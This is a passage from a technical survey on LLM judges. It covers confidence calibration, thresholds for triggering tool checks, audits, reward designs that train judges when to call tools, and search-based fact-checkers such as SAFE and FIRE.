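Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, where one response is correct and the other is subtly wrong. They measured expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of verdicts in group i and N is the total. These are some of the results for stated confidence:

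| Judge | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 76.9 | 12.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7 | 39.3 |
| Mistral Nemo | 20.3 | 74.2 |

Most judges were overconfident, and the less accurate judges were generally more overconfident. Measuring confidence differently did not reduce GPT-4o's error, which was 45.1 points with token probabilities and 47.1 with repeated samples. The figures for the weakest models may be exaggerated. Mistral Nemo's accuracy of 20.3% is far below chance, so the scoring may have counted ties, or verdicts that changed with the order of the responses, as wrong.

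A trigger needs wrong verdicts to have lower confidence than right ones, and calibration error doesn't show whether they do. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured this for newer judges in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. JEV is a commercial service that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. When its confidence is low, the researchers pass the case to GPT-6 Astra, which is much more expensive. The second step is another judge instead of a tool, but the trigger works the same way.

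The rule worked well on ordinary benchmarks. With a threshold fixed in advance, the system sent 31% of 1,610 new response pairs to GPT-6. It was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone, at 41% of the fee. On JudgeBench, where JEV, the first judge, is much weaker, the system sent 65% of pairs to GPT-6. In a later test on two new sets of difficult pairs, it sent 74% and matched GPT-6's accuracy, but saved only a quarter of the fee. The system therefore sent more pairs to GPT-6 where JEV was less reliable, as it should.

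### The judge that is wrong and sure

Checks triggered by low confidence miss the errors a judge makes confidently. JEV gave 12% to 21% of its wrong preference verdicts a confidence of 0.9 or more. For GPT-6, which had to state its probabilities, the share was 25% to 41%. Checking only verdicts with confidence below 0.9 would miss all of these errors. GPT-6 is more accurate overall, but its confidence gives less warning when it is wrong.

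JEV's confidence was at least 0.9 on 3,744 items. Its accuracy on them was 94.7%, so about 200 of its verdicts disagree with the benchmark, though the benchmark's labels may be wrong in some of those cases. GPT-6 scored 94.4% on the same items, so passing them to GPT-6 would not have raised accuracy.

Li and colleagues found that JEV's confidence was worse at separating right verdicts from wrong ones when the wrong response was more elaborately written. The probability that a wrong verdict had lower confidence than a right one was 0.84 when the two responses had similar styles, but 0.76 when the wrong response was more elaborate. On long prose without a reference answer, every language-model judge they tested was close to chance but still confident.

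The tendency to accept plausible text has the same effect. *SAGE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a search-based judge much like TALE and reports that judges without outside evidence systematically accept wrong answers and invent reasons for them. A judge that has written a convincing reason for its verdict will probably not report doubt.

Reversing the order of two responses is another test for uncertainty, since an unsure judge may change its verdict. It does little to reveal confident errors, because a confident judge tends to repeat its mistake. JEV changed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs after a reversal, and its confidence was 0.9 or more on only 3 of those 95.

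### A worked example with a moving threshold

In an invented example, a judge assesses 1,000 claims of five kinds. The tool is right 95% of the time, and each call carries a penalty equal to 1% of the value of a right verdict. By the earlier formula, a check is worth making when the judge's actual accuracy is below 94%.

| Kind of claim | Number | Stated confidence | Actual accuracy | Worth checking? |
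|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar names | 100 | 0.60 | 70% | Yes |
| Simple sums | 200 | 0.80 | 97% | No |
| Details of quotations | 300 | 0.90 | 85% | Yes |
| Recent events | 200 | 0.97 | 75% | Yes |
| Well-known facts | 200 | 0.97 | 99% | No |

The judge's average confidence is 87.8% and its accuracy is 86.7%, so it looks well calibrated overall. But it is underconfident about sums and badly overconfident about recent events. Assume that whenever a check runs, the system adopts the tool's answer. Raising the threshold then has these effects:

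| Check when confidence is below | Calls | Skipped checks | Needless calls | Right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 600 | 0 | 867 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 500 | 0 | 892 |
| 0.85 | 300 | 500 | 200 | 888 |
| 0.94 | 600 | 200 | 200 | 918 |
| 1.00 | 1,000 | 0 | 400 | 950 |

Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 makes the results worse because it adds checks only on the sums, which the judge does better than the tool. At 0.94, the right threshold for a calibrated judge, the system still skips all 200 checks on recent events. The judge is equally confident about well-known facts, so no threshold can send one group to the tool without the other.

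Checking everything gets 950 right. The ideal policy checks only names, quotations and recent events, and gets 962 right with 600 calls. The trigger at 0.94 also makes 600 calls but gets 44 fewer right, because it uses 200 of those calls on sums.

### Doubt that no search can resolve

The opposite failure occurs when the judge has good reason to be unsure but no tool can help. Suppose there are also 200 claims about whether a letter sounds warm. The judge gives each a confidence of 0.60 and agrees with most readers 60% of the time. Verdicts based on a search for advice on warm letters would be correct only 55% of the time. Any threshold above 0.60 would trigger a needless search for all 200 claims, and if the system adopted the results, it would have 10 fewer correct verdicts.

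Low confidence may even be the correct response. If readers are evenly split between two letters, a calibrated judge should give each a probability of 0.5, and no search should change that. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) similarly distinguishes tasks with a correct answer, where calibrated confidence helps flag likely errors, from matters of preference, where it preserves valid differences of opinion. Repeated sampling cannot distinguish the two, because a judge may give different answers in either case.

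The rule therefore needs an estimate of how checkable a claim is as well as how uncertain the judge is. The designer has to estimate the tool's accuracy, a in the earlier threshold of a − c, separately for each kind of claim. At a cost c of 0.01 per call, the threshold is 0.94 for a date, which a search can settle with 95% accuracy, and 0.54 for the tone of the letter, where a search is 55% accurate. With a single threshold for both, the judge will either skip checks on dates or search needlessly when assessing tone.

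Estimating a is a separate task that the systems described here mostly don't attempt. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that UrduFactCheck cannot distinguish subjective claims from factual ones. In a sample of 180 of its errors, 13 involved vague, subjective or disputed claims. A router like the one Findeis and colleagues built could assess beforehand whether a tool suits the claim. A designer could also record how often each tool corrects the judge on each kind of claim, and use the results to set the thresholds.

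### Recalibration on labeled cases

If a judge's confidence is too high, a designer can collect cases with known answers and adjust the scale. One common method, temperature scaling, divides the log odds of the stated confidence s by a constant T:

g(s) = σ(log(s / (1 − s)) / T)

Here σ converts log odds back into a probability. The earlier judge, which gave a probability of 0.97 to claims it got right 70% of the time, needs a T of about 4.1 to turn 0.97 into 0.70. That is below the 0.94 trigger, so the judge would then run the check. It would also change its verdict if the tool contradicted it.

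Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested how well such adjustments carry over between eight kinds of task. Most of their 13 judges were small open models, and one was Claude Sonnet 4.5. In their main experiment, Platt scaling fitted on a different task made the probabilities worse in 34% of transfers. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 labeled cases from the new task made them worse in 9%.

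But temperature scaling cannot change the order of the cases. Afrin and Shihab prove that this is true of any strictly increasing adjustment. For a trigger with one threshold, recalibrating this way is the same as moving the threshold on the original scores. In the example of 1,000 claims, it could never rank the sums above the quotations.

A more flexible adjustment could replace each stated confidence with the accuracy measured at that level. Confidence on the sums would rise from 0.80 to 0.97, so they would no longer trigger a check. The two groups at 0.97 would both fall to 0.87, their combined accuracy, and the system would check all 400. This gets 954 right with 800 calls, which is better than checking everything. It still wastes 200 calls on well-known facts, because the score alone does not distinguish them from recent events.

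Better probabilities can also lead to worse decisions if the threshold stays fixed. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, a system accepted a verdict when its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise abstained, which carried a penalty. An adjustment fitted on other tasks pushed many scores below 0.5, so the system accepted 37% of cases instead of 74%, and its average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

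Choosing the threshold directly from local results may be safer. Li and colleagues used about 100 labeled cases and chose a threshold that looked safe even after allowing for sampling error. The risk of losing more than two points of accuracy was about 5%, compared with about 45% when taking the threshold that looked best. Setting a separate threshold for each kind of work reduced the risk to under 1%.

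### Random audits of confident verdicts

A designer can also check some verdicts at random, however confident the judge was. Suppose the system in the example audits 40 of the 400 verdicts with a confidence of 0.97. It would find about five errors on average. A judge that is right 97% of the time would make about one, and would make five or more in fewer than 1% of such audits. If most of the errors concern recent events, the designer can require checks on claims about such events.

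The audit corrects few errors, since a 10% sample contains only about 10% of them, but it reveals errors that the trigger consistently misses. Li and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which three low-priced judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors, so a similar judge would make a poor auditor. A person or a tool that can settle the question would be better.

Audits can also correct an overall result. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of cases that the judge has also graded. The sample shows how often the judge passes good work (q₁) and how often it fails bad work (q₀). If the judge passes a share P of all work, the standard correction for the true share of good work is

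θ = (P + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For example, if a judge passes 80% of answers, with q₁ = 0.95 and q₀ = 0.70, the corrected share is 77%. Estimating q₁ and q₀ requires a random sample of all verdicts, because auditing only the confident ones would give misleading values. The correction does not fix individual errors, so it is more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether to accept a particular patch.

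### Thresholds that depend on the stakes

The threshold should also reflect how much harm each kind of error does. In the earlier patch example, if both errors are equally harmful, a free test that is 95% accurate can change the verdict when the judge's probability that the patch is good is between 0.05 and 0.95. If a false pass is nine times as harmful, the range becomes 0.32 to 0.994. A judge that puts the probability at 0.20 can then fail the patch without running the test.

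Varying the threshold requires no new information from the judge, and it directs more checks to the verdicts that could do the most damage. But it sets the threshold for those verdicts at high confidence levels, which are the hardest to verify. If an audit finds no errors in n verdicts, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Confirming that a judge is right 99.4% of the time when it reports 99.4% confidence would therefore take about 500 audited verdicts without an error.

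## Training experiments that reward the right calls

Training can change when a judge decides to call a tool, whereas a threshold controls its checks from outside. In reinforcement learning, the judge attempts cases with known verdicts, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the steps in the better attempts more likely. The scoring therefore affects what the judge learns about when to check.

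### How a reward changes the use of tools

Most of the methods below use a procedure called GRPO or a close relative of it. The judge makes a group of attempts at the same case, with some randomness, and each attempt i receives a reward Rᵢ. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes the judge more likely to repeat what it wrote in attempts with a positive advantage, including any decision to call a tool, and less likely to repeat what it wrote in other attempts.

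Suppose a judge attempts a letter-counting case eight times, earning 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. It runs code in four attempts and gets all four right. It guesses in the other four and gets two right. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. The average advantage is +0.58 for the attempts with code and −0.58 for the guesses, so the judge learns to run code on cases like this, although nobody labeled the case as needing a check.

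### TIR-Judge's reward

Xu and colleagues add conditions on format and tool use to the reward for a right verdict:

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × [R_t = 1 and R_f = 1])

The bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. R_c is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. R_t is 1 if the judge makes at most three calls and all its code runs without errors. R_f is 1 if the output follows the required format. On prompts about safety or general helpfulness, R_f is 1 only if the judge also makes no tool call.

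| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right verdict, one clean call | 1 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 1 |
| Right verdict, four clean calls | 1 × (0.1 + 0) = 0.1 |
| Right verdict, two calls, one with a syntax error | 1 × (0.1 + 0) = 0.1 |
| Right verdict on a safety prompt, one clean call | 1 × (0.1 + 0) = 0.1 |
| Wrong verdict, with or without calls | 0 |

The first three calls carry no penalty, but a fourth cuts the reward by 90%. Three calls allow more than three checks, because one program can test several requirements on both responses.

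The error rule could also penalize a judge for running a useful test. When a judge tests a response that contains a faulty program, a crash may be the evidence it needs. But if the judge's own code doesn't catch the exception, the crash could count as an error and reduce the reward to 0.1. Xu and colleagues report no runtime errors, even for the untrained model, so either the judges caught such crashes or the count leaves them out.

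The rule also discourages checks while the judge is still bad at writing code. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time without code and 93% with it, and 5% of its attempts with code contain an error. Its expected reward with code is 0.93 × (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1) = 0.888, below the 0.90 it can expect without code. If the error rate fell to 1%, the expected reward with code would rise to about 0.92, making code the better choice, but by then the judge might rarely try it on such cases.

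### Training and results

The training set has 26,361 examples, mostly math, code, reasoning and checkable instructions. About 19% are helpfulness or safety prompts that fall under the no-tool rule. Xu and colleagues trained two versions of the judge. TIR-Judge-Distill first learns to imitate about 10,000 successful judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash and is then trained with reinforcement learning. TIR-Judge-Zero has no teacher and alternates between reinforcement learning and imitating its own best attempts.

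After training, TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scored 80.8% on IFEval pairs, compared with 60.8% for the untrained Qwen3-8B with the same interpreter. Scores also rose from 52.5% to 68.9% on IFBench, from 54.9% to 69.3% on CodeJudgeBench and from 85.2% to 94.0% on competition math. In the pointwise format, the IFEval score rose from 34.0% to 77.8%. The testing rules give half credit for a tie, so ties cannot explain the untrained model's 34.0%.

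The judge also helped choose among answers. Qwen2.5-32B solved 3 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 in a single attempt. When TIR-Judge-Zero 8B picked from 16 attempts by comparing them in pairs, it chose a correct answer for 13 problems. RRM, a text-only judge with 7 billion parameters, did so for 8.

These gains combine the effects of tools and of practice at judging. To separate the two, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data without code execution. The judge with code was consistently more accurate on reasoning and instruction following, but the text-only judge did slightly better on the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench.

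This comparison is the best evidence that a judge can learn to benefit from a tool. It doesn't show how well the judge decides when to call the tool, because Xu and colleagues don't report how often the judge ran code on each kind of prompt. The small loss on chat and safety could come from a few remaining needless calls, or from the judge learning less about those prompts while also learning to write code.

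### Rewarded lucky guesses

TIR-Judge's formula appears to give the full reward to a lucky guess made without a tool call. An attempt with no code contains no faulty code and stays within the limit, so its R_t should be 1. Xu and colleagues don't state this case, but the no-tool rule depends on it. If R_t were 0 for attempts without code, no verdict on a safety prompt could earn more than 0.1.

The reward therefore doesn't penalize skipping a check when the guess is right. In the group of eight attempts above, the two lucky guesses each received the same +0.58 as the attempts that ran code. Guessing still gets less reward on average, because wrong guesses get none. With enough training, this reward favors checking wherever it makes the judge clearly more accurate, so lucky guesses mostly make learning slower and noisier.

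They do more damage in the stage where TIR-Judge-Zero imitates itself. For each prompt, Xu and colleagues sample four attempts, discard those that earn less than full reward, and keep one of the rest, preferring the shortest or the one with the fewest calls. If they go by the number of calls, a lucky guess beats every attempt that checked. Suppose a judge guesses in a quarter of its attempts and half of those guesses are right, so one attempt in eight is a lucky guess. The chance that at least one of four attempts is a lucky guess is

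1 − (7/8)⁴ ≈ 0.41

Lucky guesses would then make up about 41% of the examples for such prompts, but only 12.5% of the attempts. The later round of reinforcement learning can undo some of this. A simple safeguard would be to keep an attempt without calls only if the judge is also right in several more attempts without calls. A judge guessing at random between two answers would be right in all of four extra attempts only one time in 16.

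### A sum inside a "helpfulness" prompt

Suppose a user asks for a friendly note telling four roommates what each owes on a $347 bill. One response gives the right share, $86.75, and the other is warmer but asks for $84.25. One line of Python would show which is right. If this prompt comes from the helpfulness data, a judge that runs the line and picks the right response earns a reward of 0.1. A judge that guesses is right half the time and earns 1 when it is, for an average of 0.5.

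Let q be the judge's accuracy without the tool and a its accuracy with it. On these prompts, a call earns more only if

0.1a > q

This is impossible for a pairwise judge that does at least as well as chance, because q is at least 0.5 and 0.1a is at most 0.1. The rule therefore discourages every call on these prompts, even when the check would be decisive. The rule depends on which dataset the prompt came from, but it should depend on the claim being judged.

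How often this happens depends on the 4,000 helpfulness examples from HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences across diverse tasks. The harm is limited for facts such as dates, because a Python interpreter usually can't look them up. TIR-Judge-Zero 8B scored 64.8% on the factual part of RewardBench 2, compared with 82.7% for Claude Opus 4, although their overall averages were only three points apart. The same rule would do much more harm to a judge with a search tool, because many requests for help and many safety questions depend on facts that it could look up.

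### OpenReward pays extra for the right search

Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a judge to compare long answers that require outside knowledge. It can search Wikipedia, scientific papers on arXiv or medical papers on PubMed. Its reward is

R = R_EM + sign(R_EM) × λ × R_tool

R_EM is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one, R_tool is 1 for choosing the right tool and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.5. A right verdict therefore earns 1.5 with the right search and 1 without it, while a wrong verdict earns 0 either way. Unlike TIR-Judge's formula, this one rewards a lucky guess less than a verdict based on a check.

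When Hu and colleagues rewarded the judge only for right verdicts, it stopped searching, wrote shorter responses and became less accurate. They call this "lazy searching". When they rewarded tool use even after a wrong verdict, the judge searched too much. They describe these changes but don't report call counts.

The lazy searching shows that the noise from lucky guesses can matter in practice, but the training data may have encouraged judges to search lazily. To make each pair, Hu and colleagues had a model answer one question twice, once with a source document and once without. The answers can differ in ways that reveal the label. In one printed pair, the first answer begins with a statement that the provided information doesn't cover the subject, so a judge can reject it without searching.

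The finished OpenReward judge, based on Qwen2.5-7B, was right on 91.3% of pairs across three sets built in the same way. RM-R1, a text-only judge of the same size, reached 68.0% after further training on the same 27,000 pairs. The comparison is imperfect because RM-R1 had already had other training, and the search tools may have returned the documents that the better answers were based on. On two outside benchmarks, OpenReward averaged 78.5% and the text-only RRM 78.1%, so search helped little on pairs that weren't built around missing documents.

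The bonus for searching can reward needless or even harmful searches, because a search now earns more than a direct verdict whenever 1.5a > q. If a judge is right 97% of the time without searching (q = 0.97), a search that lowers its accuracy to 70% (a = 0.70) still earns more on average, 1.05 compared with 0.97. Requiring a correct verdict prevents the judge from earning rewards for searching alone, but it doesn't stop these searches. This problem doesn't show up in OpenReward's training data, because Hu and colleagues designed every question to need outside evidence.

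### AutoTIR charges for the wrong tool

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTIR*, trained a model that does tasks and can use both a search engine and a code interpreter. Its reward combines a score for the choice of tool with a score for the answer:

r = 0.1 × r_act + 0.9 × r_out

On knowledge questions, the reward r_act is 1 for searching and −1 for running code. On math problems, it is −1 for searching and 1 for running code. On general instructions it is always 1, so the model can try calls freely and learn from the result. A right answer to a math problem earns 1.0 with code, but 0.8 if the model also ran a search. The training data also includes simple questions that the model could already answer without tools, which encourages it to answer those directly.

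Removing the penalty for using the wrong tool lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks tested, by between 0.2 points on one set of knowledge questions and 4.4 points on competition math. Training raised the model's average on ten benchmarks from 21.8% to 46.0%. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell from 67.7% to 51.0%, but that was still well above the 13.1% scored by ToRL, a similar model trained only to use code.

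AutoTIR's reward penalizes irrelevant calls but not redundant ones. Wei and colleagues report "tool productivity", the number of right answers divided by one more than the number of calls. Dividing accuracy by this figure gives about 1.16 calls per problem for AutoTIR on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, compared with 1.02 for ToRL. AutoTIR solved 83.7% of these problems when told not to use tools and 88.5% when allowed to use them, so it seems to have called a tool on most problems it could already solve.

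Wei and colleagues also tried forcing the model to use tools on instructions about length, keywords and letter counts. Its IFEval score fell from 51.0% to 44.4%. This drop may not carry over to judges that are required to count, because the model was writing the text that had to meet the requirements. A judge counts letters in a finished text, which is easier to combine with a script.

AutoTIR shares one of TIR-Judge's problems, because its rule depends on the kind of prompt. If a math problem depends on a city's current population, the model has to search for it and is then penalized for using the wrong tool.

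### Why a flat price also removes needed checks

If a judge can't predict which checks will correct an error, a small fixed penalty for every tool call makes it less likely to call a tool at all, even when the check would help. During training, the penalty applies to every call, while the benefit appears only in the attempts where the check corrects an error. If the judge could estimate how much each check would improve its verdict, a fixed penalty that matched the resources a call uses would be ideal.

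GRPO can make this much worse, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a check raises a judge's accuracy from 80% to 100% and each call subtracts 0.05 from the reward. In a group of eight, four attempts check and four don't. There is a 41% chance that all four unchecked verdicts are right. If they are, the rewards are 0.95 with a check and 1 without one, with a mean of 0.975 and a standard deviation of 0.025. The advantages are −1 for checking and +1 for skipping, and they would be the same if the penalty were only 0.001.

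There is also a 41% chance that exactly one unchecked verdict is wrong, in which case the attempts that checked have an advantage of only +0.31. Averaged over all outcomes, the advantage of checking is about −0.18, so training would discourage a check that corrects one verdict in five, even though its expected gain is four times the penalty for checking.

TIR-Judge's training avoids this problem by dropping groups in which every verdict is right or every verdict is wrong. In this example, dropping the groups with no errors makes the average advantage of checking positive again. A designer could also skip the division by the standard deviation.

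A flat penalty on tool calls doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy much. The 7B model that Zeng and colleagues trained with one lost only about a point on average. The model could still have skipped calls it needed, if making fewer harmful calls offset the loss.

#### OTC compares each attempt with the best one

Optimal-tool-call training, or OTC, is a 2025 method for models that do tasks. Instead of applying a fixed penalty for each call, it measures an attempt's efficiency against the fewest calls made by any correct attempt in the same group, according to *CARE-PO* (2026). If a case needs three calls, the model therefore shouldn't lose reward for making them. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) summarizes OTC as reducing excessive calls while preserving accuracy.

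The comparison suits math problems, where a model almost never guesses the right answer. A pairwise judge that guesses is right half the time, and a single lucky guess sets the standard at zero calls. If two of the eight attempts are guesses, at least one is right 75% of the time, and every attempt that checked then looks wasteful. *CARE-PO* raises a related objection, that the standard drifts as the model changes. If a judge gradually stops checking, its lucky guesses set the standard more often.

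OTC also seems to work best with few calls. *AdaTIR* (2026) limits the models to one call per problem when comparing its method with OTC, because OTC's developers had found that allowing several could make training unstable. A judge that must check a dozen claims would need more calls. *CARE-PO* adds that each training run with a method like OTC fixes one balance between calls and accuracy. A designer who later wants a more careful judge has to retrain it, whereas changing a trigger's threshold requires no training.

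### Rewarding the evidence a case needs

Long, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Making Every Tool Call Count*, go further and specify which evidence each training case requires. Their models answer questions about images and can crop an image, search with it or search for text. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, uses the trained model's practice runs to write a sequence of necessary steps for each question. Each step has a goal, a suitable tool and the information the model should get from the result.

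During training, another model judges each call. It decides whether the call was aimed at a goal on the path, and whether the model's next piece of reasoning contained the required information. With the published weights, the reward for the path is

R_path = (0.7I + 0.3G − 0.3M − 0.1D) / N

I is the number of required pieces of information the model obtained, and G is the number of goals it aimed at. M is the number of calls that matched no goal, and D is the number of repeated calls for the same goal. The total reward adds half of R_path to the rewards for the answer and its format.

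Skipping one step of a two-step path reduces the reward by 0.25. A call that matches no goal reduces it by 0.075, and a repeated call by 0.025. A lucky guess with no calls still earns the reward for the answer but misses the 0.5 available for the path. Skipping a needed check therefore loses more reward than making an unneeded or repeated call, whereas a flat penalty per call would penalize the extra call and not the skipped check.

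The penalty for repeating a call is also small enough that a second try can be worthwhile. If a search had the right goal but found nothing, repeating it reduces the reward by 0.1/N and adds 0.7/N if the second search succeeds. If p is the probability of success, repeating the search is worthwhile when 0.7p > 0.1, which means it needs more than a one-in-seven chance of success.

#### Fewer calls at about the same accuracy

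Long and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with SenseNova-MARS-8B, the strongest similar model in their tests. On questions that need a search, their model averaged 1.89 calls and 60.6% accuracy, compared with 2.54 calls and 58.1% for SenseNova-MARS-8B. On questions about fine visual detail, their model averaged 1.08 calls and 83.4% accuracy, compared with 1.86 calls and 81.9%. The models' training also differed in other ways, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

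Other comparisons changed the reward. A model trained only on right answers made 3.11 calls per question and was right 69.6% of the time. A model trained with the full path reward made 1.55 calls and was right 69.7% of the time. The path reward seems to have halved the calls without reducing accuracy, but the model trained only on answers had half as many training examples. A third model was rewarded for aiming at the right goal but not for obtaining the information, and it was not penalized for repeats. It made 5.36 calls per question, and its accuracy fell to 55.5%. In one case it found a video game's release date with its first search, then searched eight more times for the same date.

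OpenReward had a similar failure when it rewarded tool use regardless of the verdict. In both experiments, the model earned credit for calls that looked suitable, whether or not they helped, and made too many calls.

#### What a judge would need

The same reward could train a judge. For the letter in capitals, the path would have two steps, which are to count the O's and to compare each response with its capitalized copy. A judge that guessed the right response would get a lower reward than one that made both checks. For the note to the roommates, the path would include the division even though the request as a whole is about helpfulness.

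A mistake in one of these paths would teach the judge to skip a needed check or make a useless one. Long and colleagues use one model to write the paths and another to score the calls. People who reviewed 100 of the scoring model's decisions agreed with 97% of them, but this review didn't test whether the paths were right.

The method also does little to teach a model when to make no call. Only 5 of the 4,855 questions used to train the main model needed no tool, and the formula divides by N, so it is undefined when N is zero. On one set of 500 high-resolution images, the trained model made 1.1 calls per question, mostly to crop the image, a tool it hadn't had in training. It was right on 79.4% of these questions without tools and on 81.2% with them. Using tools corrected 44 wrong answers and made 35 correct ones wrong. Training a judge to avoid needless calls would require many examples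 that need no tool, and a separate reward for answering them without a call.

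## Comparisons of compulsory checking with the judge's own choice

A designer who doesn't want to rely on a judge's training can make the checks compulsory. The best-known procedures for doing this split an answer into factual claims and search the web for each one. Researchers have compared these procedures with fact-checkers that decide when to search. A fact-checker is a judge of accuracy, so these results apply to judges more directly than results from question answering do.

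### SAFE and its fixed searches

Jerry Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). Suppose it has to assess this invented answer to a question about the Eiffel Tower:

"The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889 and was the tallest structure in the world until 1950. My grandparents got engaged at the top. No view in Europe is lovelier, and sunset would be a beautiful time to propose there."

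The date 1950 is wrong, because the Chrysler Building in New York overtook the tower in 1930. SAFE takes five steps:

1. It splits the answer into short statements of one fact each.
2. It rewrites each statement to make sense alone, so "It was the tallest structure" becomes "The Eiffel Tower was the tallest structure".
3. It asks whether the statement is relevant enough to check, and drops it if not.
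4. It writes a search query, reads the results and writes another, up to five times.
5. It decides whether the results support the statement.

SAFE does not let the model stop searching early when it is already confident. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 calls per relevant claim, eight to the language model and five to the search engine. In their tests, SAFE averaged 107 searches per answer.

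The price of running SAFE has fallen along with the price of models. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) needed 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another with GPT-4, and the fixed instructions for the rewriting and relevance steps alone cost about $1.70. Later that year, another team ran SAFE on 559 claims with the smaller GPT-4o mini for $3.36, or 0.6 cents per claim, of which $2.93 went to searches.

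Running every search doesn't guarantee a good verdict. Zheng and colleagues used SAFE with GPT-4.1 on long answers that people had labeled claim by claim. SAFE accepted 65.6% of the unsupported claims, slightly more than the 61.5% that GPT-4.1 accepted without searching. On a second benchmark, searching lowered the share from 74.2% to 64.0%. These percentages cover only claims that a system worded much as the benchmark did, so each system was scored on a somewhat different set of claims.

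Later tools have mostly kept SAFE's outline but changed which claims they look up. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still used VeriScore, described next, as its main measure of accuracy, running it with GPT-5. *VeriFastScore* (2025) introduced a faster successor, in which a small trained model extracts and verifies all the claims together. FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, first has the model judge the claims it is confident about, then searches for evidence only on the rest.

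### Sorting claims before the search

SAFE took its instructions for splitting text from FActScore, an earlier method designed for biographies. Song and colleagues point out that most other writing mixes facts with advice, examples and opinions, and that SAFE extracts all of these. They also found that SAFE's relevance step sometimes removes claims that a search could have settled.

VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, each describing a single event or state with whatever details of time and place a reader needs to identify it. The model reads the neighboring sentences as it extracts each claim, so it can replace "it" with "the Eiffel Tower" without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore then searches once for each claim, using the claim as the query, and reads up to ten results.

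Three people compared the lists of claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts, judging which list had more verifiable and less unverifiable content. They preferred VeriScore's list in 334 of 360 judgments. The comparison put SAFE at a disadvantage because Song and colleagues left out its relevance step to save time and money. It measured the quality of the lists, not the accuracy of the verdicts.

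A good sorter would treat the Eiffel Tower answer like this:

| Statement | Kind | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The tower opened in 1889 | Verifiable and widely known | Search if unsure |
| It was the world's tallest structure until 1950 | Verifiable, less familiar | Search |
| The writer's grandparents got engaged there | Has a definite answer, but no public record | Leave out |
| No view in Europe is lovelier | Matter of taste | Leave out |
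| Imagine proposing there at sunset | Not a claim | Leave out |

Suppose the answer's score is the share of its claims that the search supports. With the right sorting, there are two claims and one has support, so the score is 50%. Sorting errors change it in different ways:

- If the sorter drops the claim about 1950, the score rises to 100% and the only false statement goes unexamined. This is a skipped check, even though every claim that reached the search engine got its full set of searches.
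- If the sorter keeps the grandparents and the view, SAFE can make ten more searches, find support for neither and give a score of 25%.
- If the sorter adds two trivial facts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is a tower", the score rises to 75%. SAFE split one sentence about a museum into four overlapping claims, the first of which was "Longwood House is a place".
- If the sorter leaves "it" in place, the search may return pages about some other tall structure. To avoid losing context, the verifier in *DeepFact* (2026) reads a whole report before it checks any claim in it.

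Opinions lower the score and trivial facts raise it, so a benchmark average could look reasonable while the scores of individual answers are badly wrong.

A single search may not settle a claim, even a verifiable one. Annotators read the search results for 320 claims that GPT-4 had extracted as verifiable, and found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a true but obscure claim lowers an answer's score as much as a false one.

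A claim can also be easy to verify but not worth verifying, such as "3.2 is a number", one of the claims SAFE extracted. In a pairwise comparison, a claim that both answers make is usually not worth verifying either. The fact-checker in *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists where the two answers disagree and then checks only those points.

### FIRE: answer now or search again

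FIRE gives the fact-checker the choice that SAFE withholds. Xie, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *FIRE*, a different team from the one that studied over-searching, describe each step as

f(c, E, k) = an answer if the model is confident, otherwise a search query

Here c is the claim, k is the information the model has from training, and E is the evidence so far. E starts empty, so the model can give a verdict without searching. If it reaches the search limit, it has to answer with what it has.

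The researchers used the 559 claims mentioned above to compare FIRE with SAFE and with a version of FIRE that could not search. Each score in this table is the average of the F1 for true claims and the F1 for false ones, and each cost is the total for all 559 claims.

| System | FacTool-QA | FELM-WK | BingCheck | Model cost | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, GPT-4o | 0.805 | 0.700 | 0.760 | $6.34 | $2.93 |
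| FIRE, GPT-4o | 0.790 | 0.700 | 0.775 | $3.35 | $0.60 |
| No search, GPT-4o | 0.725 | 0.710 | 0.795 | $1.70 | – |
| SAFE, GPT-4o mini | 0.770 | 0.595 | 0.740 | $0.43 | $2.93 |
| FIRE, GPT-4o mini | 0.730 | 0.620 | 0.790 | $0.14 | $0.20 |
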